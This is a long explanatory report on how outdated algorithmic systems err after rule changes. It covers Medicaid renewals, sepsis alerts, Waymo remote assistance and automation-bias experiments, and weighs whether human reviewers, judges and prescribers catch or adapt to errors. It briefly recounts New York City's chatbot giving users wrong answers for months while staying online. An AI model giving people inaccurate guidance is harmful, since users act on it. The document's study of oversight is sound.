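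The letter gave states several ways to protect people while programmers worked on the repair. Staff could check every household that had not returned its form and renew by hand the members who still qualified, though CMS noted that this might not be feasible where the numbers were large. The state could also suspend renewals for households with more than one member, or extend coverage for the people at risk by up to 12 months without checking them. A state that could not identify the people affected had to restore coverage for whole households and, if it chose to suspend renewals, had to suspend them for everyone.

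Both suspension and extension would let some people keep insurance they no longer qualified for. CMS evidently preferred that to letting eligible children lose theirs.

The repairs were slow, even though the problem was in ordinary code. Daniel Tsai, the CMS official who signed the letter, said states might need several months (Kozminski, 2023, *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements*). According to CBPP's *Unwinding Watch*, states still had to send CMS a document on their compliance with the renewal rules by the end of December 2024. These states had no model to retrain and no labels to wait for, yet the repair could take far longer than the two days assumed for the benefits office's added rule. An organisation should not assume that a repair will be quick just because its rules are in code.

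Restoring coverage retroactively can pay a family's medical bills, but it can't make up for appointments they skipped because they thought they were uninsured.

### What reviewers could do, and what a switch could do

In all five incidents, people were already handling individual cases or had to start. The table lists this work alongside the steps that changed the whole system.

| Incident | Case review | System-level intervention |
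|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Staff respond to each alert | Michigan pauses the alerts within four weeks |
| Card fraud | Banks review high-scoring payments | FICO advises a higher threshold |
| Waymo | Remote agents answer each request | Waymo pauses the service, then updates every car |
| New York chatbot | Users check each answer themselves | The city closes the chatbot after 22 months |
| Medicaid | State staff renew people by hand | CMS orders a halt after about five months |

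Case review worked worst when the system determined how many cases people handled. The sepsis model sent nurses more alerts as the wards became busier with very sick patients, and Waymo's cars sent more requests as the streets became harder to clear. The interventions that worked at Michigan and Waymo reduced the number of cases reaching people, as did FICO's. They did the opposite of lowering the escalation threshold, which Wang and Rachev recommend on theoretical grounds when a model drifts and reviewers have time to spare.

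Reviewers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. It is unknown whether this contributed to the incident, but people can only correct a system's mistakes if they know the rule that applies, and traffic rules differ between countries.

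The broad interventions had drawbacks. Pausing the sepsis alerts stopped the correct ones too, and FICO's higher threshold let through more fraud at scores between 850 and 900. Extending Medicaid coverage spent public money on some people who no longer qualified. State officials could have avoided that expense by checking families one at a time, if the state had enough officials. Where staff can handle the number of cases, a sensible plan is to stop the harmful decisions for everybody at once and then review cases individually before starting again.

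These organisations all first eased the problem by pausing something, changing a number or telling people to be careful, rather than by retraining. An out-of-date system can therefore do much less damage than its retraining lag suggests, as long as someone with authority over it intervenes early.

That condition held in some places and not in others. FICO's analysts could advise every client, and CMS could threaten states with the loss of federal money. San Francisco's dispatchers knew what was wrong within minutes and spent the evening on the phone to a company that could act. In New York, the mayor knew about the errors within days and had the power to remove the chatbot, but chose to leave it running. New York's experience suggests that overseers must be willing to act on a problem, as well as know about it and have the power to act.

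### Failures that nobody reports

People noticed these failures because they were hard to ignore. Nurses hear alerts, and a row of empty taxis blocks a street. If the pandemic had instead pushed the sepsis scores down, Michigan's nurses would have received fewer alerts than usual during an unusually busy period, and few would probably have complained. The records would have shown that the patients the model missed had sepsis, but someone would have had to investigate to connect those cases with the model.

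Most organisations in surveys by FICO and the consultancy McKinsey were not regularly monitoring their AI programs after launch, according to the Reuters report on FICO. The report also quotes Aparna Dhinakaran of Arize AI, which sells monitoring software, as saying that people typically discover a problem only when it affects the business two months later. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but the article's other examples are consistent with it. The software company Unity expected to lose $110 million in sales after its ad-targeting tool deteriorated, partly because it had been trained on corrupted data. The property company Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million after its forecasts led it to pay too much for them. Losses that large show up in a company's accounts, but a benefits office that refuses the wrong people saves money, so its accounts would look better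 than before.

Organisations also choose what to publish about how they handled these problems. FICO supplied the figures for its own success, and in its press release CMS credited the government's "swift action" but said little about the five months before the letter. Waymo is not the only self-driving company that withholds information. When Senator Markey's office asked seven of them how often remote staff intervene, all seven refused to answer. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out what share of difficult situations remote staff resolve, or how close they come to being overwhelmed on an ordinary evening.

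Even an honest and complete account would lack a comparison. To find out whether Michigan was right to pause its alerts, researchers would need to compare outcomes for its patients with sepsis with outcomes at similar hospitals that left the alerts on. Wong and colleagues had alert counts from other hospitals over the same weeks, but they didn't count how many patients with sepsis got treatment in time.

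## Experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

Michigan's nurses knew something was wrong with the sepsis alerts because the number of alerts rose suddenly. A caseworker who checks one refusal at a time gets no such warning and has to find the mistake in the file. Researchers measure how often professionals catch such mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their answers with those of people who received correct advice or none.

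### Professionals given wrong advice

The experiment closest to the benefits office involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules and asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control the share that was correct, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

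The researchers compared correct and wrong suggestions on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers had received a wrong one. Caseworkers without a suggestion got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four or five options. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the easiest questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds from the 75% caseworkers scored without a suggestion.

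The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed it about 70% of the time, and their agreement with the better and worse chatbots did not differ significantly. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. They also ignored a lot of good advice, scoring 76% on average with chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate.

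If caseworkers spotted errors this poorly, one of the benefits office's plans would achieve little. Under that plan, they review 30 of the 150 affected claims each day and are assumed to decide all 30 correctly. If they corrected the model only a quarter of the time, roughly the rate on easy questions with wrong advice, they would prevent seven or eight wrongful refusals a day. Over 60 days the office would wrongly refuse about 8,550 people, compared with 9,000 without any review.

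Specialists in one benefit might do better. The Los Angeles caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those caseworkers in the analysis because real casework is full of distractions, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

Physicians resisted wrong advice more often in a study of skin disease, perhaps partly because they had to answer first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its medical sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736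 decisions, or one in eight. In those decisions, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%.

When physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases. Their choice seems to have depended largely on the sources. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support for the model's.

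The result still suggests that people may miss errors caused by rule changes. An outdated answer can cite a genuine source, such as the benefits office's old regulation, and a caseworker would have to check the regulation's date to see the problem.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a trial for physicians who had already taken a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

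The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than this gap. Both groups got sound advice on three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice the average across all six. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest losses, an earlier one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.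 Users of a model that becomes outdated overnight have also come to trust it before it starts making mistakes.

The table compares the four experiments. In the second row, the first figure for unaided accuracy covers the questions the model got right, and the second covers those it got wrong. In the third row, the last figure covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy with no advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
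|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 benefits caseworkers | 0–47% | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| 46 dermatology physicians | 12.5% | 73% / 52% | 90% | 34% |
| 44 AI-trained physicians | None or half | Not tested | 85% | 73% |
| 27 radiologists | 30% | Not tested | 80–82% | 20–46% |

Other studies found smaller effects, and professional skill seems to offer some protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, even though they reported trusting those less. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgment in a study by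 Küper and colleagues.

The total harm also depends on how often the model is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the wrong answer and made their diagnosis worse. A rule change can turn a low error rate into a high one overnight. The benefits model refuses 400 people a day, and once the limit rises, 150 of those refusals are wrong. Caseworkers who review refusals would then face a higher error rate than the radiologists did.

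### When people improve on a model

The caseworkers' inability to judge their chatbot fits the results of earlier online experiments. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some participants a risk score. The score improved people's predictions, but those who saw it still did worse than the score alone. They also judged both the score's accuracy and their own poorly. The score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

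Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

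After a rule change, both situations exist in the benefits office, because an informed caseworker should do better than the model on the affected claims but not on the rest. The meta-analysis compares averages over whole tasks, so applying it to part of a caseload is an inference. That inference is consistent with the earlier calculation, which favoured sending caseworkers only the affected claims.

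Later trials have not overturned the general result. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

### Child-welfare workers who rejected bad scores

Better evidence for human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect need an investigation. A statistical tool gives them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some miscalculated scores. This created a natural experiment, because staff were using the scores to make real decisions.

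*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff drew on their experience and on information from outside the tool, and recommended investigating some families with low scores.

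"Less likely" does not mean that staff caught most of the errors. The study also measured mistakes against the score that a properly working tool would have shown, so it would not have counted errors that arose only because the model was outdated. If the county had changed its definition of neglect, the tool could have calculated every score as designed and still misjudged many families.

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) later ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met to choose which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult the tool's score from 1 to 20, based on past child-welfare records. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions, but were free to ignore it.

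Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to other information, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone. The estimate comes from a simulation, because a trial arm without human judgment was legally and practically impossible. They also doubt that online experiments like Green and Chen's can predict what happens in complex social services. That doubt seems reasonable, since a member of the public reading a short profile has none of the information that a social worker gets from a caller. But the trial used a tool that worked, so it does not show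 whether the teams would have noticed an outdated one.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green is much more pessimistic about oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. His argument has five steps.

1. Governments use algorithms in decisions where mistakes do serious harm, and they respond to concerns about this by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm.
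2. The requirement protects the public only if that person can recognise and override bad outputs without overriding too many good ones.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore leaves most of the harm in place.
5. It also makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts blame for the results onto front-line staff who did not choose it.

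Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before relying on it. He also wants the public to have a say in the decision.

The second step applies mainly to case review. An official who switches off automatic refusals for the affected incomes must realise that the model is out of date, but need not spot errors in individual files.

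Defenders of oversight mostly dispute the third step. They argue that review fails when organisations do it badly, and that reviewers can be effective if they have training, authority, time and independent information. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is based on a similar hope. None of the experiments varied all four conditions, but together they give some idea of which ones help.

There is only weak evidence that training helps people catch a model's errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course that covered the danger of missing such errors, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

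The authority to override a model does not seem to be enough. Everyone in the experiments was free to reject the advice, yet many people still followed it when it was wrong. In Allegheny County, staff overrode wrong scores even when they had to ask permission. Officials need the authority to override a model in order to correct it, but that authority helps little if they have no reason to disagree with the model.

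More time would probably help people catch a model's errors only if they used it to check the model's answers. The Los Angeles caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so they do not appear to have spent extra time verifying its suggestions. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and were still misled by the model's errors.

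The evidence best supports giving people information that is independent of the model. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memories, and they did badly. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had other information about each family. But the physicians in Pakistan could consult conventional references, which suggests that making information available is not enough. Hotline staff have to consider the caller's report to do their job, while a physician who sees a plausible diagnosis on the screen can skip the references. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

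Software can also give a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians again diagnosed six patients and received three flawed recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. After a change in the law, however, the light could be green for a wrong answer, for the same reason that monitors that compare two models can miss the change.

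Green's third step is too strong if it means that people never catch errors in practice, because Allegheny County's staff caught some. But it is a sound warning against assuming that people will catch them, and Green is still right to demand evidence that they do. An agency can collect that evidence by slipping test files with known wrong decisions into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they correct.

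His last step is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected had they been unable to promise human oversight. But New York City left its faulty chatbot online with a stronger warning, which fits his description.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Bainbridge's warning about operators losing their skills has had one prominent test in medicine. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen for the doctor. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without the software at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

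In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
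|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. The Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, or 27% lower odds of finding an adenoma afterwards. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio is just below that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

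The Norwegian result is reassuring but has weaknesses. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them each performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase.

Both studies also concern a visual skill. A caseworker reads payslips and applies a rule to them, and that skill may fade faster or more slowly than the ability to spot a polyp. A benefits office could test this at little cost by giving caseworkers the regular manual practice that Bainbridge suggested and tracking their accuracy.

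### When the errors follow a rule

Researchers usually scatter wrong advice among the questions, so participants have no pattern to discover. A model that applies an outdated income limit, however, makes the same error for everyone in one income band. People who know this pattern can find the errors easily, but it may not help those who are unaware of it.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* mentions, the AI made systematic errors. One version, for example, was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

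Explanations might be more useful after a change in the law. It is hard to tell from a marked X-ray that a model relies too much on age. But if the benefits office's screen explains a refusal as "income above 1,500", a caseworker who knows the limit is now 1,800 can see the mistake immediately.

None of these experiments tested the most relevant case, in which reviewers are told about a new rule that the model lacks. The closest evidence is a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people how a model performed on different kinds of cases. According to Gosciak and colleagues, the study found that AI advice raised accuracy only when people had an accurate picture of the model's performance. An announcement can provide that picture if it identifies which claims the model gets wrong.

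Telling caseworkers about the new law may not be enough. A caseworker who hears that the limit has risen to 1,800 could reasonably assume that somebody has already updated the model. If the model then refuses a claim at 1,600, the caseworker might think the claim has some other problem and defer to the refusal. Caseworkers also need to be told that the model still uses the old limit.

Even a specific announcement might not change people's habits. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often in the past were more likely to agree with it again. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work. They also caution that a warning might make people distrust accurate advice. Caseworkers told only that the model is "out of date" might start overturning its decisions on the 850 claims it still gets right.

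The office can avoid some of these problems by hiding the model's decisions on the affected claims. Caseworkers cannot defer to decisions they don't see, and the office already knows that these are worthless. This is possible only because the office can tell from the rule change which outputs will be bad, whereas a hospital can rarely identify a misdiagnosis in advance.

An organisation that can't identify the affected cases so neatly could test on its own staff how much an announcement helps. It would give everyone the new rule and a set of old cases with the outdated model's decisions, then tell a randomly chosen half that the model still follows the old rule. Comparing the two halves would show how many more errors the informed staff caught in the affected cases, and how many more good decisions they overturned in the unaffected ones because they had stopped trusting the model.

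## Field studies of how fast professionals and agencies adapt

Caseworkers take time to start applying a new income limit after their benefits office tells them about it. If this takes longer than correcting the model, human oversight will miss many of the errors the model makes before it is corrected. Researchers have measured how quickly judges and doctors responded to new rules, and have partial figures for American welfare agencies.

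### Kentucky's judges after 2011

Kentucky's courts had used some form of algorithm in bail decisions since the 1970s, though not consistently. In February 2011 the state passed a law, effective that June, that made a risk assessment mandatory in these decisions. Immediate release without money bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges kept the final say.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) tracked the share of Kentucky defendants released before trial, by date of arrest, from before the law until several years after it. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the release rate rose four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the default in every case, it would have risen 37 points, to 100%. The actual increase was about a ninth of that, and within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform.

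The 37 points are an upper limit, since a legislature that lets judges override a default must expect them to do so sometimes. The comparison also covers only one state before and after one law, so other changes in Kentucky could have raised or lowered the rate.

Judges changed the terms of release more than the number of people released. According to The Intercept (2020), which reports Stevenson's research, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Some of them would probably have paid bail and gone home anyway, which would explain why overall release rose much less. The increase in release without bail also faded, with more than half of it gone by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

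Judges may have resisted the reform. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime but hardly notice when a judge keeps a harmless person in jail. Release rates also varied widely among judges. The median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while some released more than 70% and others almost none. Defendants vary between counties, but a judge who almost never follows the default is probably not weighing each case individually.

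Judges may instead have been using the discretion the law left them. A judge who set bail for a low-risk defendant broke no rule, and might have known something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. A judge could also have had good reason to distrust an outdated score. But a tool trained before a bail reform would tend to overestimate risk, which is a reason to release more people.

The release rates cannot show whether judges were resisting the default or acting on what they knew about defendants, because both explanations predict many overrides. The fading effect fits resistance, or habit, somewhat better. Judges who overrode the default only because of what they knew about a defendant would have had no obvious reason to do so more often each year, unless they had seen the people they released get into trouble. Both explanations may also apply to the same judge. Esthappan (2025),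 in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures.

The law made the risk assessment part of the bail decision, so on either reading ignorance was not the main obstacle. The judges responded within months but then gradually returned to their earlier practice, whereas a retrained model does not return to its old outputs out of habit.

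Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a statewide risk tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence. The share of eligible offenders who received such an alternative went from 34% to 33%. In New Jersey, however, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac note that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges and that two successive governors had championed criminal justice reform. The reform also changed much more than the use of a risk assessment, so the contrast with Virginia is only weak evidence that judges' incentives matter.

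### Prescribers after a reversed guideline

Doctors often have to abandon practices they were taught. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one major medical journal from 2001 to 2010, in which 27% of original articles re-examined an established practice. Of those articles, 40% found evidence that doctors should abandon the practice.

An example from British dentistry shows how long the response can take. For decades, patients with certain heart conditions took a single large dose of an antibiotic before invasive dental work to prevent endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection. In April 2008 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommended ending the practice. In *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions*, Thornhill,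 Prendergast and colleagues (2026) counted the prescriptions in each year from 2002 to 2025. Doctors and dentists in the UK prescribe that dose for almost nothing else, so the count is a good measure of how often they still followed the old advice.

The table gives the English figures for years that run from April to March. The percentages are calculated from the yearly rates.

| Period | Prescriptions per million people | Fall from the 2004–08 average |
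|---|---|---|
| 2004–08, yearly average | 2,536 | |
| 2008–09 | 1,396 | 45% |
| 2009–10 | 575 | 77% |
| 2010–11 | 464 | 82% |
| 2012–13 | 294 | 88% |
| 2014–15 | 245 | 90% |

Prescribing probably dropped to half its original level in the second half of the first year, but took until the seventh year to fall by 90%. The last few per cent may reflect deliberate exceptions rather than slow learning. Thornhill and colleagues cite questionnaires which suggest that the remaining prescriptions went mainly to patients at the highest risk.

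The instruction was about as simple as a clinical guideline can be, since following it meant no longer writing a prescription. Dentists in England also had a contractual duty to comply. A guideline that asks doctors to learn a new procedure could easily take longer to adopt.

In Scotland, whether prescribers followed the guideline depended largely on whether an official had advised them to. NICE's guidelines do not apply there, but Scotland's chief dental officer advised dentists to follow this one. Nobody gave the same advice to general practitioners (GPs), who were free to follow European guidance that still recommended the antibiotic for high-risk patients. Dentists' prescribing fell by 92% in both England and Scotland. GPs' prescribing fell by 86% in England, but in Scotland it fell at first and then rose to 16% above its original level.

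In August 2018, a Scottish dental programme issued new advice to consider antibiotics for high-risk patients again. Prescribing in the four years from 2021 was 69% higher in Scotland than in the four years before the advice, and 16% lower in England. The programme said NICE had endorsed its advice, but NICE's guideline did not make this clear. Thornhill and colleagues think English dentists either had not heard of the advice or assumed it applied only in Scotland. It was November 2024, more than six years later, before NICE directed clinicians across the UK to the advice.

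Quick uptake may not have been good for patients. Hospital admissions for endocarditis rose from 26 to 55 per million people a year in England, and from 24 to 34 in Scotland, where prescribing had fallen less. Thornhill and colleagues say their data do not establish cause, and an earlier English study, *Investigation of the impact of the NICE guidelines regarding antibiotic prophylaxis*, reports that research on this question had reached no consensus. If the old practice did protect people, the Scottish GPs who continued it were right to do so. Their decision also gave researchers a group to compare with England, which they would not have had if every prescriber in Britain had switched at once.

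### Why some practices changed late

National totals don't show how differently individual practices behave. In *Variation in responsiveness to warranted behaviour change among NHS clinicians*, Walker, Pretis and colleagues (2019) used software to find when each English general practice changed its prescribing, and by how much. They looked at two changes that practices were supposed to make: replacing Cerazette, a branded contraceptive pill, with its cheaper generic version, and switching the antibiotic they used for urinary tract infections.

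Practices varied substantially in how quickly they responded. Ben Goldacre, who led the study, told the GP magazine Pulse that some changed much later than others, and some made a rapid, coordinated switch while others moved gradually. The size of the change varied less. Walker and colleagues put the median change at 66% for the contraceptive and 38% for the antibiotic.

The smaller antibiotic figure doesn't necessarily mean that doctors disobeyed the guidance. Public Health England made nitrofurantoin the first choice because about a third of urine samples had shown resistance to the older drug, trimethoprim. The Bennett Institute's *How can we improve the management of necessary changes in clinical practice?* (2019) explains that the guidance still allowed trimethoprim where the risk of resistance was low. Doctors had to judge that risk for each patient, whereas swapping a brand for its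 generic version takes no judgment.

Much of the delay over the antibiotic seems to have come from organisations rather than individual doctors. At the time, local bodies called clinical commissioning groups (CCGs) planned and paid for care, and the NHS later offered them money if their GPs made the switch. *Why did some practices not implement new antibiotic prescribing guidelines* (Croker, Walker and Goldacre, 2019) examined the ten CCGs that still used the most trimethoprim and the ten that used the least.

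The slowest CCGs had done little to change prescribing. Nine of the slowest ten had a formulary, the list of drugs that a local health body recommends to its doctors. According to the Bennett Institute, all nine still listed trimethoprim as the first choice for uncomplicated infections, compared with two of the fastest ten. None of the slowest CCGs had an active plan to change prescribing, while five of the seven fast ones with data on this did. Five of the fastest ten paid practices to switch, and none of the slowest did.

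The comparison covers only a few CCGs, all picked from the two extremes, so it cannot show which of these measures worked. A CCG that cared about the guidance would probably have taken several at once. But a GP in a slow area who looked up the local advice would have found the old drug listed first. A language model that retrieves from an outdated document collection fails in the same way.

Building a rule into software can help people adopt it faster. *Improving antibiotic prescribing for adults with community acquired pneumonia* followed the clinicians in a hospital emergency department for three and a half years. Prescribing improved slowly when news of the recommended antibiotics spread informally, and the improvement slowed over time. Teaching sessions for staff brought no dramatic change. The largest improvement came immediately after the hospital introduced software that advised doctors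 on what to prescribe, though some of that improvement may have been due to the software's novelty.

Junior doctors left that department every three months on average, so the hospital had to keep repeating its training. Software keeps applying the same rule when staff change, but it also does so when the guidance changes, which gives the hospital another system to update.

### Food assistance after the 2025 law

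The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy groceries. The federal government pays for the benefits and the states decide who gets them. A law signed in July 2025 will make a state pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more, with the share depending on the rate. FOX 9's *SNAP payment errors hit $10.1B nationwide, surpassing federal threshold* reports that the charges could start on 1 October 2027 and that fiscal year 2025 is the first year whose errors could count towards them.

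The national error rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 and 10.62% in 2025, according to Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026). The 2025 fiscal year ended on 30 September, and less than a quarter of it came after the law, so the 10.62% is better treated as a baseline than as evidence that the law reduced errors.

The Department of Agriculture published that figure on 24 June 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. On the same timetable, the rate for the first full fiscal year under the law would appear in about June 2027, nearly two years after the president signed it. A state that waited for the official rate before correcting its procedures would be like a lender waiting for old loans to end.

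Some state agencies had begun to change their routines within about a year of the law, more than a year before any charge could fall due. Reason cites a survey from early 2026 by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and the association that represents state human services agencies. The survey found that states were expanding staff training, strengthening their quality checks and adopting new technology to find errors.

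Reason treats this as evidence that financial penalties work, while New Jersey's human services commissioner argues that they will not improve accuracy. The survey shows that states are spending money and effort on the problem, but it does not show that errors have fallen.

Error rates also vary widely among agencies in the same federal programme. Nine states had rates below 6% in 2025. Minnesota's overpayment rate rose by more than 56% in one year, to 9.86%, so an agency's accuracy can get much worse as quickly as a model's can.

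Slow uptake of new rules explains only some of these errors. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* quotes specialists who say most errors are unintentional and blame complicated rules, changes in people's working hours, missing paperwork, outdated systems and agency mistakes. Still, a benefits office should not assume that its caseworkers will decide claims almost perfectly once it stops using the model. The SNAP rate measures money paid wrongly, not the number of wrong decisions, but it suggests that the 10% error rate assumed earlier for caseworkers was not too pessimistic.

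In the 2023 Medicaid renewals, five months passed before the federal order, and compliance documents were still due at the end of 2024. Legislatures also fall behind schedule, and the European Union postponed its own requirements for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

### Three speeds, and the matching model updates

An institution adapts to a rule change in three ways, each at a different speed. Its staff learn that the rule has changed, they change how they decide individual cases, and the organisation updates its forms, manuals and software. Each of these has a counterpart in updating a model, and people do not always adapt faster.

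People have the clearest advantage over models in learning that a rule has changed. Kentucky's courts had four months between the law's passage and its start, and any official who reads an announcement knows the new rule the same day. A deployed model depends on such people to pass the rule on, so when an organisation maintains its own model, the time its staff take to learn of a change is part of the retraining lag. If an English dental practice had run an advice chatbot in 2019 and nobody there had heard of the Scottish advice, nobody would have added it to the chatbot's documents. The chatbot might have found the advice through web search, although the language models tested on German law often failed to find the right version that way.

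Caseworkers and an outdated model are more closely matched on individual decisions. Suppose the benefits office gave all 150 affected claims a day to caseworkers, and they adopted the new income limit as quickly as English prescribers gave up the antibiotic. They would get about 20,600 claims wrong in the first 250 working days and another 8,500 in the second year. The outdated model gets all 150 wrong every day, so it would make the same 29,100 errors in about 194 working days.

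In this example, a model that the office corrects after 60 working days makes 9,000 errors and then no more, far fewer than the caseworkers make. If the office has to wait 215 days for late labels to reach the training data, the model makes about 32,000 errors, slightly more than the caseworkers. It would do much worse if it were left unchanged for 13 years, as the first EuroSCORE was.

Real caseworkers should be quicker than this, because an income limit leaves less room for disagreement than a clinical guideline does, and a supervisor can check whether someone has applied it. But the prescribers' record suggests that caseworkers may still be slow to adapt in the first weeks, when the office needs its reviewers most. The prescribers' uptake averaged 45% over the first year and was presumably much lower in the first 60 working days.

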